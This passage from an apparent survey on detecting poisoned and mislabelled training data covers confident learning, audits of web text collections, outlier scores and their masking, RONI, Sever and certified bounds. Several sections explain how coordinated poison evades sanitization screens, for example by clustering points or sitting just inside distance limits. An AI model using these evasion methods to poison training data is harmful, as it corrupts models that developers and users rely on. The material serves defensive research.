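| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs | 26% | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 75% | 10.12% |

The share of correct flags varies so much between datasets that deleting everything the program flags would be a mistake. In CIFAR-10, doing so would remove about four good examples for every bad one. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) reports the same variation across tabular datasets.

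These rates are also too low, because they leave out errors that the program missed. Experts reviewed a sample of the ImageNet images that the program had not flagged and found a problem with 16% of them, which would put the total nearer 20%. More than half of these problem images showed two valid classes and did not have a plainly wrong label. People disagree about such cases. Guo compared the ImageNet relabelling by Volkov and colleagues with an independent one, which gave a higher error rate of 15.7%. The two relabellings agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of images.

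Confident learning does much worse when the errors follow a rule. Seven students spent about two years checking all 400,000 RVL-CDIP documents by hand and found that about 10.5% had faulty labels. Of the "letters" that they moved to another category, 84% were memos. Larson and Leach then ran confident learning on the 40,000 test pages with eleven different models. It found only 10–23% of the labels that the reviewers had marked as wrong or doubtful, and the most accurate model found the fewest. Models trained on these labels had learned to classify many memos as letters, so their predictions matched the wrong labels. An attacker who consistently flipped the labels of one kind of example could presumably hide the flips in the same way if they were common enough among examples of that kind.

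Laboratory tests with random errors therefore overstate how well these methods work. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) presents a different detector, which scores how suspicious each label is. On CIFAR-100, a randomly chosen wrong label scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one 99% of the time when the errors were artificial, and 91% when human annotators had made them.

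Using many models seems to help find wrong labels. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, borrowed a technique from exam design that relates the answers to each question to the test-takers' overall ability. Land used 114 language models as the test-takers, and 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong labels. Some of the errors came from older datasets that the benchmark makers had copied without checking.

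### What inspections of large text collections have found

A collection of several hundred million documents is too large for anyone to read, but software can count what is in it. Elazar and colleagues built counting and search tools and used them on more than 35 terabytes of data. About half the documents in RedPajama, a collection made to imitate the training data of Meta's LLaMA model, were exact duplicates. The most frequent duplicate in OSCAR, a multilingual web collection, was a notice about registering to log in, with 1.8 million copies. C4, whose makers had removed exact duplicates, still had clusters of pages generated from templates, which were detectable because far more documents than expected had exactly the same length.

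The researchers also searched four collections for the questions in 82 test sets. For 15 of the test sets, at least one collection contained 5% or more of the questions. A model trained on such a collection may score well on the test because it has seen the questions before. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a similar search for documents that share a run of ten words with a test question. It reports 841 such documents per billion tokens in a filtered web collection and an average of 735 in synthetic text that language models had written from it, so rewriting the text evidently does not remove the overlap.

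More recent inspections have looked for unwanted content. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, counted tokens with at least three Chinese characters in 11 Chinese collections and used a language model to sort them into categories such as pornography and gambling. Unwanted categories made up 83% of these tokens in OSCAR's Chinese text, but only 0.5% in WuDao, a more carefully selected collection. Most ordinary Chinese words are shorter than three characters, so the percentages probably overstate how much of the text is bad, but the differences between collections are still large.

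The unwanted share of a dataset can change greatly over time. In the Chinese part of Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many training collections, it was 35% in 2021, 63% in 2023, 35% again in 2024 and 80% in 2026. A developer who checked one snapshot could not assume that the next would be similar. A fixed list of bad words would not help much either, since 96% of the unwanted tokens appeared in only one of the 11 collections examined.

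Zhang and colleagues made their pipeline 148 times faster by running it on a 0.25% sample of the text. Its estimates for each category had a relative error of about 4%. But the sample missed 23% of the tokens in the full collection, presumably the rarer ones, which could well include a backdoor trigger. Later sections return to word-frequency filters and how well they work against deliberate poisoning.

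A developer with enough computing power can score every document. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used a safety classifier to score a sample of about 1.15 trillion tokens from Dolma 3, which took 579 hours of processor time on specialised chips. The classifier rated 4.7% of the distinct documents as harmful. Such a classifier can miss poisoned documents, because it looks for offensive or dangerous content and they may not contain any.

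### How much a random sample can find

Human reviewers notice things that no one thought to count, but they can read only a small sample. If 0.1% of a dataset is poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 examples has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of containing no poisoned examples. A team would have to review about 3,000 examples for a 95% chance of including at least one that is poisoned.

Reading a random sample of documents is an impractical way to find a few hundred poisoned ones in a web-scale dataset. C4 has about 365 million documents. If 250 of them were poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 would have roughly a 1-in-1,500 chance of containing one. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have to read about 4.4 million documents, which would take one person more than 35 working years at a minute per document.

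Choosing the sample by source is much more efficient than sampling at random. In the bank's data, firm D labelled 19 gift-card payments as genuine. A random sample of 400 payments has about a 54% chance of including at least one of them. If the bank instead reviews 100 payments from each firm, the chance is over 99% for the same amount of work.

A reviewer must also recognise the poison. If people spot only half the poisoned examples they see, the chance of finding none in 1,000 rises from 37% to 61%. Reviewers can miss patterns, too, when they read only a sample. Larson and Leach first estimated an error rate of 8.1% from 16,000 training documents, but their full review put the comparable figure at 9.0%. They suggest that some errors became apparent only after annotators had seen many documents. For example, press releases appeared under both "news article" and "presentation", and annotators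 noticed how uneven the split was only after reviewing much of both categories.

Inspection is most useful against crude corruption, such as impossible values, and corruption that clusters in one source, week or template. It also finds many wrong labels if the errors are not too consistent. It is weak against clean-label poison and against a few corrupt examples spread over many accounts. The Alan Turing Institute's short guide *Data Poisoning Detection* adds that it is often hard to tell whether an odd example is poison or just unusual.

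### How cleaning removes rare but valid data

That uncertainty makes deletion risky. Suppose a set of 100,000 wildlife photographs includes 300 of pangolins, and a cleaning rule deletes the 1,000 photographs whose labels a model rates as least likely. Because the model was trained on few pangolins, 240 of the 1,000 might well be correctly labelled pangolins. The dataset would then shrink by only 1% and average accuracy would hardly change, but 80% of the pangolin photographs would be lost.

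Confident learning is prone to flagging correctly labelled images as mislabelled. When Northcutt and colleagues used it, its false positives included a view of a runway from inside an aeroplane and a close-up of part of an old sewing machine.

Filtering text can disproportionately remove writing by or about particular groups of people. The makers of C4 removed every page that contained a word on a blocklist. *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that this list removes a disproportionate amount of African American Language. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) summarises evidence that it is also more likely to remove pages that mention marginalised identities. The same review describes a quality filter for GPT-3's training data that favoured writing from larger schools in wealthier, urban areas. Some common methods of cleaning tabular data have similar effects.

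Removing suspected bad annotators can also harm a dataset. A worker who reads carefully but often disagrees with the majority gets a low agreement score, much like one who answers at random. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) reports that filtering out supposed spammers distorts the distribution of labels.

Heavy filtering isn't always worthwhile, either. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) calls it an open question whether quality filters help, and notes that the makers of RefinedWeb left them out and used the computing power to remove duplicates instead. A cautious team would quarantine suspect examples, count them by class, source and dialect, and have someone read a sample from any group that had lost an unusual share. In the wildlife set, that count would show the missing pangolins before training began.

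## Scoring examples for how unusual they are

An outlier screen removes suspect examples automatically. It first fits a detector to the data, which can be as simple as averaging each class. It then scores every example, discards those that score above a threshold, and passes the rest on for training.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, give the usual reason for expecting anomaly scoring to work. Poison that resembles the clean data has little effect on the model, so an attacker has to add unusual examples.

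### Five scores

Koh and colleagues tested five scores, chosen to cover a broad range of methods. In the formulas below, x is the example's list of features, c is the average of the class it is labelled as, and ‖ ‖ means straight-line length.

- Distance to the class centre: ‖x − c‖. An example scores high if it is far from the average of its class in any direction.
- Distance along the line between the class centres, known as the slab score: |(c₁ − c₂) · (x − c)|, where c₁ and c₂ are the two centres. Only differences along that line count, since they are the ones that make an example of one class look like the other.
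- Training loss. The defender trains a first model on all the data, suspect examples included, and scores each example by how badly the model fits it. For a support vector machine, a standard classifier, the loss is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where y is the label (+1 or −1) and f(x) is the model's output.
- Distance from a low-dimensional subspace: ‖x − Px‖. Features tend to vary together, so a few directions can describe most of the clean data. Px is the part of the example that those directions capture, and the score is the size of what they leave out.
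- Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. With k = 5, the value used in the study, an example scores high unless at least five others are close to it.

The scores can disagree completely. For example, a spam filter might count only sales words and dates. Suppose its training data has many genuine emails with neither, and many spam emails with four sales words and no dates. It also has two odd emails labelled "genuine". Email A has three dates and no sales words, and email B has three sales words and no dates. If two emails are too few to affect the detectors, the scores are as follows.

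| Score | Email A | Email B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to class centre | 3 | 3 |
| Slab | 0 | 12 |
| Training loss | 0 | 1.5 |
| Distance from subspace | 3 | 0 |
| Distance to fifth-nearest neighbour | 3 | 1 |

Email B is probably mislabelled spam, and the slab and loss scores both flag it. The subspace score misses it because its sales words vary in the same way as they do in the rest of the data. Email A is only unusual, and the defender would gain little by deleting it.

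### Masking

Poison can also distort the detector, because the detector is usually fitted to the same data it has to clean. Statisticians call it masking when outliers distort the fit enough to hide themselves. In the values 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 30 and 30, the two 30s are outliers, but they pull the mean up to about 15.7 and the standard deviation up to about 9.1. Each 30 is then only 1.6 standard deviations from the mean, so a rule that discards anything more than three deviations out would keep both. Even if both values were 3,000,000, they would still be only 1.6 deviations out.

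Outliers shift the mean towards themselves and increase the standard deviation, which limits how many standard deviations from the mean they can be. Suppose a share ε of the values sits at a single point, at distance d from the average of the others. The overall mean is then (1 − ε)d from that point, and the standard deviation is at least d√(ε(1 − ε)). The ratio of these is at most √((1 − ε)/ε), which is exactly 3 when ε = 10%. A rule that flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean therefore can't catch a group that large, however extreme its values.

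The earlier left-and-right classifier shows the same effect. Two poisoned examples at +12 are each about 3.5 standard deviations from the average of the left class, so the rule catches them. If there were four, each would be only about 2.5 standard deviations away, and all of them would pass.

Medians are much harder to distort. The median of the seven values is 10. Their distances from it are 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 20 and 20, and the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 1. Multiplying it by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for bell-shaped data. The robust score of each 30 is therefore 20/1.48, or about 13.5, which is above any sensible threshold.

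This works only while the outliers are a minority. With four 30s among the seven values, the median would be 30 and the uncorrupted values would look like the outliers. The formula also divides by zero when applied to the counts of a typical word, because most emails do not contain the word and the median absolute deviation of its count is therefore zero.

Masking affects some of the five scores more than others. A few poisoned examples cannot move the centre of a large class far, at least once the screen removes the most distant ones, but they can easily distort the nearest-neighbour score because poisoned examples in a small clump are each other's nearest neighbours. This is one of the weaknesses that purpose-built attacks exploit.

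### Voting among micro-models

*Data Sanitization* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2007) proposed a way to avoid masking in intrusion detectors. These detectors learn what a server's normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic contains an attack, the detector learns to treat the attack as normal and misses it from then on.

The method assumes that any particular attack appears for a limited time. The researchers cut 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices and trained a small detector, called a micro-model, on each of the 100 slices. They then ran another 100 hours of traffic through all the micro-models. For each packet (the unit in which networks carry data), a micro-model output 0 for normal or 1 for abnormal. The packet's score was the average of these outputs:

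score = (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w₁₀₀L₁₀₀) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀₀)

Here L is a micro-model's output and w is its weight. The weights were either all equal or proportional to the number of packets in each slice, and the proportional weights worked slightly better. The researchers discarded packets that scored above a threshold, V, and trained the final detector on the rest.

If an attack occurred in five of the slices, five of the 100 micro-models would learn it as normal. The other 95 would output 1, so with equal weights the packet would score 0.95. The best results came from setting the threshold V between 0.15 and 0.45. At 0.45, an attack could pass only if at least 55 micro-models had learned it as normal.

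A fuller account, *Casting out Demons* (2008), reports tests on three servers with two existing detectors, Anagram and Payl. The table shows how the detectors, trained with and without the cleaning step, performed on another 100 hours of traffic.

| Detector and server | Attacks detected, uncleaned | Attacks detected, cleaned | False-positive rate, uncleaned | False-positive rate, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
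| Anagram, www1 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% | 76.8% | 0.84% | 6.64% |
| Payl, www | 40% | 61% | 6.02% | 10.43% |
| Payl, lists | 64.2% | 86.5% | 64.14% | 2.40% |

Payl improved less because it measures how often each byte value occurs, and some of the attacks had byte frequencies similar to those of normal traffic. Cleaning also raised the false-positive rate in five of the six cases. Even Anagram's low rate of 0.10% on the www1 server meant 776 false alarms for 99 real attack packets. The detection rates cover only the attacks the researchers knew about.

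The vote fails if an attack continues without a break. When the researchers put one attack packet into every slice, and into the traffic used to train the final detector, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. They suggested that servers share models of the traffic they had rejected, so that an attacker would have to target all of them at once. In tests where only one of three servers was poisoned, sharing brought that server's detection rate back to 100%. A version that took under half a minute raised the false-positive rate, while a slower one that took 11 to 33 minutes did not.

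Sharing models creates a risk, because a dishonest partner could submit one that makes other servers discard good data. Cretu and colleagues warned that even without sharing, the method removes rare but legitimate traffic, because most micro-models were not trained on it.

### Reject on Negative Impact

An unusual example may be harmless, so another approach measures harm directly. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) introduced Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), which tests how each new example changes a model's accuracy.

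They designed it for SpamBayes, a filter that learns how strongly each word suggests spam. In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends spam containing tens of thousands of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to associate those words with spam. When such emails made up 1% of the training data, the most effective practical version of the attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

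RONI tests a new email as follows.

1. Draw 20 emails at random from the existing pool for training, and another 50 for checking.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the new one.
3. Compare how many of the 50 each filter classifies correctly.
4. Repeat with fresh samples, five times in all, and average the differences.
5. Reject the new email if it makes the filter substantially less accurate.

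The training sample is small because one email in 10,000 has too little effect to measure, while one in 21 can change the results noticeably. In the first experiment, each dictionary-attack email reduced the number of legitimate emails classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average. None of the 120 ordinary spam emails tested reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between the two figures caught every attack email with no false positives.

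RONI had drawbacks in a larger follow-up experiment. It again caught every dictionary-attack email, but it also rejected about 3% of harmless ones. With no attack under way, the share of legitimate mail that the filter classified correctly fell from 97% to 95% after this cleaning, while the share for spam rose from 80% to 87%. Training also took roughly 100 times as long, which would be impractical for a large neural network.

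RONI did badly against focused attacks, which aim to block one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. It rejected only 7% of the attack emails when the attacker could guess a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. The target email was not among the 50 used for checking, so the accuracy test mostly missed the damage. RONI would probably miss most backdoors too, because the checking examples would not contain the trigger.

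### Fitting the detector to trusted data

Suspect examples cannot distort a detector fitted only to trusted ones. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) tried this with simple two-class models. They fitted a separate detector to the trusted examples of each class, and set each detector's threshold so that a chosen share of those examples, such as 99%, passed. They discarded any new example that scored above the threshold for its labelled class.

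Each poisoned example in the test was calculated to do as much damage as possible, with no attempt to hide it. On a spam dataset, adding 20 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones (ε = 16.7%) raised the error rate from 11.2% to 19.5%. Screening by distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour kept it at 11.4%. On images of the digits 1 and 7, the same proportion of poison raised the error rate from 3.7% to 39.1%, and screening reduced it to about 7%.

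Screening was less effective against a cruder attack, in which the attacker only switched the labels of existing examples in a spam dataset. The error was 18.0% without screening and 14.9% with it. The switched examples did less damage than the calculated ones, but they looked more like genuine members of their new class.

In these experiments, the defender had 200 trusted emails to screen 200 clean training emails and the added poison. With that much trusted data, the defender could instead train only on the trusted emails, probably with much the same accuracy. The method makes more sense when a small trusted set can screen a much larger collection. The researchers had this use in mind but did not test it.

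### Choosing the threshold

A strict threshold removes more poison but also more clean data. The digit experiment shows this drawback, and the table gives its error rate after screening with the nearest-neighbour score at three thresholds.

| Share of trusted examples that would pass | Error with no poison | Error with 20 poisoned per 100 clean |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 3.7% | 39.1% |
| 99% | 3.9% | 7.0% |
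| 95% | 4.2% | 7.0% |
| 90% | 4.4% | 7.9% |

The loosest threshold did as well as any against this attack, because the poisoned examples were so far from the clean ones. Stricter thresholds only reduced accuracy. Against poison that lies closer to the clean data, the defender might need a stricter threshold and have to accept the lower accuracy.

Defenders without trusted data often discard a fixed share of the examples. Koh and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 5% of each class in tests with up to three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones. Even if the score separated poisoned from clean examples perfectly, removing 5% of the earlier set of 100,000 examples, 500 of them poisoned, would delete 4,500 clean ones. If 8,000 were poisoned, the same rule would leave 3,000 of them in place. Defenders need to know the poison fraction to choose the share well, and they usually have no reliable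 estimate of it.

Setting the share of examples to delete separately for each class protects rare classes. In the earlier wildlife dataset, deleting 1% of each class would remove three of the 300 pangolin photographs instead of 240. But if an attacker had put 50 poisoned photographs in the pangolin class, at least 47 would remain.

### Industrial detectors trained on contaminated data

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, show how much the choice of detector matters when the training data is not clean. They tested 11 detectors on sensor records from SWaT, a water-treatment plant built for research. The detectors were meant to learn normal operation and then flag attacks on the plant.

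The researchers contaminated the normal records by adding attack records at random, adding the attack records closest to the average normal record, or putting random noise into some of the normal records. The contamination ranged from 1% to 10% of the clean training data. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. The table shows each detector's F1 score after training on clean data and its lowest score after training on contaminated data.

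| Detector | What it measures | F1, clean training | Lowest F1, contaminated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error when a neural network compresses and rebuilds a sequence of records | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | How sparse a record's surroundings are compared with its neighbours' | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detector | Variation in the angles between a record and its neighbours | 0.87 | 0.20 |
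| Autoencoder | Error when a neural network compresses and rebuilds one record | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest record | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class support vector machine | Position relative to a boundary around the normal data | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Principal component analysis | Distance from a low-dimensional subspace | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histogram score | How rare each reading is, taken separately | 0.77 | 0.76 |
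| Cluster-based outlier factor | Distance from the main clusters | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | How few random splits separate a record from the rest | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from the centre, estimated after trimming outliers | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The five detectors that did best after clean training all lost a lot of accuracy when their training data was contaminated. In their worst cases, three of them did no better than an alarm on every record, which would score about 0.22 because 12% of the test records were attacks. Adding attack records equal to 1% of the clean data cut the nearest-neighbour detector's score from 0.85 to about 0.34. If the training data contains a few similar attack records, a later attack has close neighbours and looks normal.

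The most stable detectors summarise the whole dataset, so a small group of records has little influence on them. They were also less sensitive to begin with. The isolation forest performed no worse when its training data was contaminated, but it missed 42% of attacks even when trained on clean data. Trimming outliers before estimating the centre gave only partial protection.

Random noise in the normal records had little effect on any detector, though the researchers tested only one fairly low level of it.

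The experiment may exaggerate the damage to the neighbour-based detectors. For all but the LSTM autoencoder, Ozbek and colleagues split the records at random, so the attack records added to the training data could have been recorded moments before or after those in the test set. Other conditions favoured the detectors. The researchers set every threshold using clean, labelled data that included known attacks, which few plants would have, and they did not design the contamination to defeat any particular detector.

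Some newer detectors give suspect examples less weight instead of deleting them. *CLEANet* (2025) does this while training on industrial time series. *Anomaly detection under contaminated data* (2025) describes a method that trains an autoencoder, gives less weight to the examples it rebuilds badly, and repeats. *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data* compared such methods and found the largest gains on time series, though these gains required much more computation.

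## Why coordinated poison can pass outlier screens

Unlike the contamination in the water-plant tests, the contamination Koh and colleagues used was designed to get past detectors. In a study first released in 2018 and published in a journal in 2022, they tested it against the five scores described earlier: distance to the class centre, the slab score, training loss, distance from a subspace, and distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour.

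The defender in these experiments removes the highest-scoring 5% of each class and then trains a linear classifier, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. The attacker can add up to three examples for every 100 clean ones and chooses both their features and their labels. The attacker knows the clean training data, the test set and the training method, but not which of the five screens the defender will use, so the poison has to pass all of them. The researchers tested the attack against each screen separately and judged it by its result against the most effective one.

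| Dataset | Task | Clean training examples | Features | Error without poison | Error with 3 poisoned per 100 clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | Digit 1 or 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | Little change |
| Dogfish | Dog or fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron | Spam or legitimate email | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB | Good or bad film review | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29% |

On the Enron emails, one poisoned example per 100 clean ones was enough to raise the error to 13%.

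Older attacks were far less effective. One that only switched labels added about two percentage points to the Enron error, even though the defender screened only by distance to the class centre. Another, which adjusts the features of each poisoned example separately, could not raise the error above 10%, even after the researchers modified it to stay within the screens' limits.

So little poison can cause so many errors because training minimises a loss, and the loss on one badly misplaced example can outweigh the losses on hundreds of ordinary ones. If training minimised the number of mistakes instead, three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones could cause at most three extra mistakes on the clean ones. A model with more would make more mistakes overall than the model trained without poison, even if that model got every poisoned example wrong. Koh and colleagues suggest capping the loss per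 example, but this makes training harder and might let an attacker steer it towards a bad solution.

### Poison in tight groups

The nearest-neighbour score is the easiest to evade. Suppose the clean examples of a class have the whole numbers from 1 to 20 as their values, and the attacker adds examples around 60, spaced 0.1 apart.

| Examples | Distance to fifth-nearest neighbour |
|---|---|
| Clean examples | 3 to 5 |
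| One poisoned example | 44 |
| Five poisoned examples | 40 to 40.4 |
| Six poisoned examples | 0.3 to 0.5 |

Each of the five poisoned examples has only four others beside it, so its fifth-nearest neighbour is a clean example far away. Adding a sixth poisoned example gives each of them five close neighbours. The poisoned examples then have the lowest scores in the class, so a screen that removes the highest-scoring examples will delete only clean ones.

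Grouping poisoned examples also makes them harder to detect with two of the other scores. A large enough group can pull the subspace towards itself, so less of each poisoned example lies outside it. Fitting a group also reduces the training loss more than fitting a single stray example, so the model that produces the loss scores is more likely to fit the group. Once it does, the poisoned examples have a low loss and look normal.

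Koh and colleagues proved that an attacker can keep the poison together without reducing the damage it does to common linear classifiers. If the screen's limits stay fixed and the region it accepts in each class is convex, two distinct points, one per class and repeated as needed, can do anything that a more varied set of the same size could. Deleting exact duplicates would not stop this, because the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

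### Poison just inside the limit

Grouping poisoned examples does not help an attacker evade the two scores based on class centres, because a little poison hardly moves the centres. But that stability also lets an attacker who knows the clean data estimate the threshold and keep the poison within it, as with the poisoned examples at +1.4 in the left-and-right classifier.

An example that passes a distance screen cannot do much harm when the data has only one feature, but it can when there are thousands. Suppose a class has 10,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical clean example is slightly off-centre in every feature, which puts it about √10,000 = 100 from the centre overall, so the threshold must be slightly above 100. A poisoned example can lie 100 from the centre in a single direction, where clean examples rarely go beyond 3. If 1% of the class is shifted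 this far in the same direction, the class average moves by one standard deviation in that direction, and the screen flags nothing unusual.

A more sophisticated detector might not do better. If the clean data in this case follows a bell-shaped distribution, the probability of an example depends only on its distance from the centre. Even a perfect model of the clean data would then assign the poisoned example a probability no lower than that of a typical clean one. Koh and colleagues cite such cases as a reason to doubt that better models of normal data will solve the problem.

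The size of the accepted region probably explains much of the difference between datasets. Images of the digits 1 and 7 are easy to separate and have few features. IMDB reviews have almost 90,000 features, most of them words only weakly related to whether the reviewer liked the film, so the attacker has many directions in which to move poisoned points.

Some screens limited the damage more than others. The distance screen was essential, because without a limit on distance an attacker can change a linear model almost arbitrarily. The slab screen reduced the damage by a few percentage points on each dataset tested, and the loss screen did the same on the Enron dataset. The nearest-neighbour and subspace screens made almost no difference.

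### Why stronger regularisation can backfire

In Koh and colleagues' tests of poisoning on the Enron data, with the distance screen in place, test error generally rose as regularisation became stronger. Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss, which limits how far any one example can move the model, so it seems a natural defence against poison. They varied its strength from a tenth of the normal setting to ten times it, while the attacker continued to plan for the normal one.

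One explanation is that a heavily regularised model is less able to fit both the poison and the clean data. A lightly regularised spam filter might fit a group of poisoned emails by putting large weights on a few words that rarely appear elsewhere, which would hardly affect other mail. Heavy regularisation rules out such large weights, so the filter has to compromise and gets more ordinary emails wrong.

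Weak regularisation is not a dependable defence either. At the weakest setting, one of the paper's three attacks produced an error below 10%, but another still reached 22%. Stronger regularisation sometimes helped the loss screen catch poison it would otherwise have missed.

### A bound on the worst case

Testing a screen against known attacks cannot rule out a better one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, looked for a limit on the damage that any attack could do to the average loss of a model trained after screening. For any candidate model, the limit is:

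average loss on the clean data + ε × (highest loss on any example the screen would accept)

Here ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. The method searches for the model that minimises this sum, because every model gives a valid limit and the lowest limit is the most informative.

Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.05 on clean data, and the worst example that could pass the screen has a loss of 2. With three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, the limit is 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11. Under the loss used in the study, every mistake has a loss of at least 1, so the error can be at most 11%. If the screen would accept an example with a loss of 30, the limit is 0.95, which guarantees only that the error will not exceed 95% and is too weak to be useful.

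The bound is approximate and depends on two assumptions. First, the loss on new data must be close to the loss on the clean training data, which requires a large enough dataset and suitable regularisation. Second, the clean examples that the screen deletes by mistake must have little effect on the model. The bound also doesn't cover ordinary neural networks, because it requires a convex loss, where training can't get stuck in a minimum that isn't the lowest.

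The bound was informative on the two image datasets. The researchers combined the distance and slab screens and gave the defender the true class centres. Even with 30 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, the bound guaranteed an error of at most 7% on the digits and 10% on Dogfish. No attack they tried raised the error above 4%.

The gap between the bound and the strongest attack found was wide on Enron and IMDB, partly because the calculation included attacks with fractional word counts, which are impossible in real emails and reviews. The datasets were also easier to attack. Three poisoned reviews per 100 clean ones raised the IMDB error from 12% to 23%, even though the screen used the true centres.

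A real defender has to estimate the centres from the poisoned data. With up to five poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, this made little difference to the results on the digits. With 30, the poison moved the centres, which rotated the line that the slab screen measures along. This let the attacker put examples well outside the original limits. The error on the digits reached 40%, compared with at most 4% when the defender knew the true centres.

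Calculating the bound also requires clean data, which a defender who suspects poisoning may not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore present it as a way to compare screens at the design stage rather than as a guarantee for a system in use. Later work extends certificates to other kinds of model. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), for example, describes a certificate that can also cover backdoors. A later section explains certificates that come from training many models on separate parts of the data.

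### Filtering by variance

Robust statistics, the study of methods that tolerate bad data, is another approach, based on the contamination models described earlier, Huber's and the stronger one with an adversary. For decades, the known methods either lost their protection as the number of features grew or took too long to compute. In 2016, researchers found methods that avoid both problems for tasks such as estimating an average.

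One of these methods uses the fact that poison can shift an average substantially only by pulling in a consistent direction, which increases the variance in that direction. In the class with 10,000 features, each poisoned example is an ordinary distance from the centre. But when 1% of the class is poisoned, the variance in the chosen direction rises from 1 to about 100, and a filter can look for that increase.

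1. Find the direction in which the data varies most.
2. If the variance there is no more than clean data could plausibly produce, stop.
3. Otherwise, score each example by its squared distance from the average in that direction.
4. Pick a random threshold between zero and the highest score, delete every example that reaches it, and start again.

The random threshold makes an example's chance of deletion proportional to its score. Here, each poisoned example lies 99 units from the overall average in the chosen direction and scores 9,801, while clean examples score about 2 on average. The filter will almost certainly delete all the poison in the first round, along with about one in 5,000 of the clean examples.

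An attacker could use smaller shifts to avoid the filter, but they would do less damage. To move the average by δ, a share ε of the examples must lie about δ/ε away from the rest, which adds roughly δ²/ε to the variance. Suppose the filter accepts a variance of up to 2 where clean data has 1. Then 1% of poison can move the average undetected by only about √0.01 = 0.1 standard deviations, compared with the full standard deviation that the distance screen permitted. More importantly, the filter's limit does not depend on the number of features.

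### Sever

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applied this filter to model training. The method first trains a model normally on all the data. It then computes each example's gradient, a list of numbers showing how strongly and in which direction the example would change each parameter. Poison that has changed the model should have large gradients that point the same way. Sever filters the gradients by variance, deletes the suspect examples, retrains, and repeats.

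Sever has a guarantee that holds even if the attacker has inspected the clean data and replaced a share ε of it. With a probability of at least 90%, it finds parameters that no small change could improve at a rate greater than a constant times σ√ε, plus any imprecision in the training itself. Improvement here means a lower loss on clean data, and σ limits how much the clean gradients vary in any direction. If the losses are convex, the parameters' loss is also close to the lowest achievable.

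The guarantee does not weaken as the number of features grows, but it requires enough clean data, with gradients that do not vary too much in any direction. Real data often varies greatly in a few directions, and poison could go undetected there. Because the theorem leaves a constant unspecified, it does not directly give an error rate for a particular dataset.

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on the Enron emails against many versions of an attack from Koh and colleagues. Without poison, the error was 3%. With one poisoned example per 100 clean ones, Sever's worst error was 7.3%. The worst errors for the other methods, which included screening by distance and by loss, ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%.

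With three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, Sever kept the error to 7% or less in 42 of 48 attacks, but in the worst case it reached 13.5%. Sever missed some poisoned examples at first because the initial model classified them correctly, which gave them zero gradients and low outlier scores. After Sever deleted other poisoned examples, the retrained model misclassified the ones that had been missed, and their scores rose. A third round of filtering brought the error down to 7.4% or less in all of the other six attacks.

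Koh and colleagues added that round after seeing the problem, while a real defender would have to decide how many rounds to run without knowing how many were needed. They also used the true amount of poison to set how many examples to delete. They chose the versions of the attacks that did the most damage against Sever, but the underlying method was not designed to beat it. They named an attack built for Sever as a useful next step.

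Sever also helped with regression, in which a model predicts a number instead of a class. On a drug-discovery dataset with ten poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, its mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 without poison. With enough poison, most of the other screens did worse than no screen because they mainly deleted clean examples, which increased the poison's influence.

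### Stealthy poison in regression

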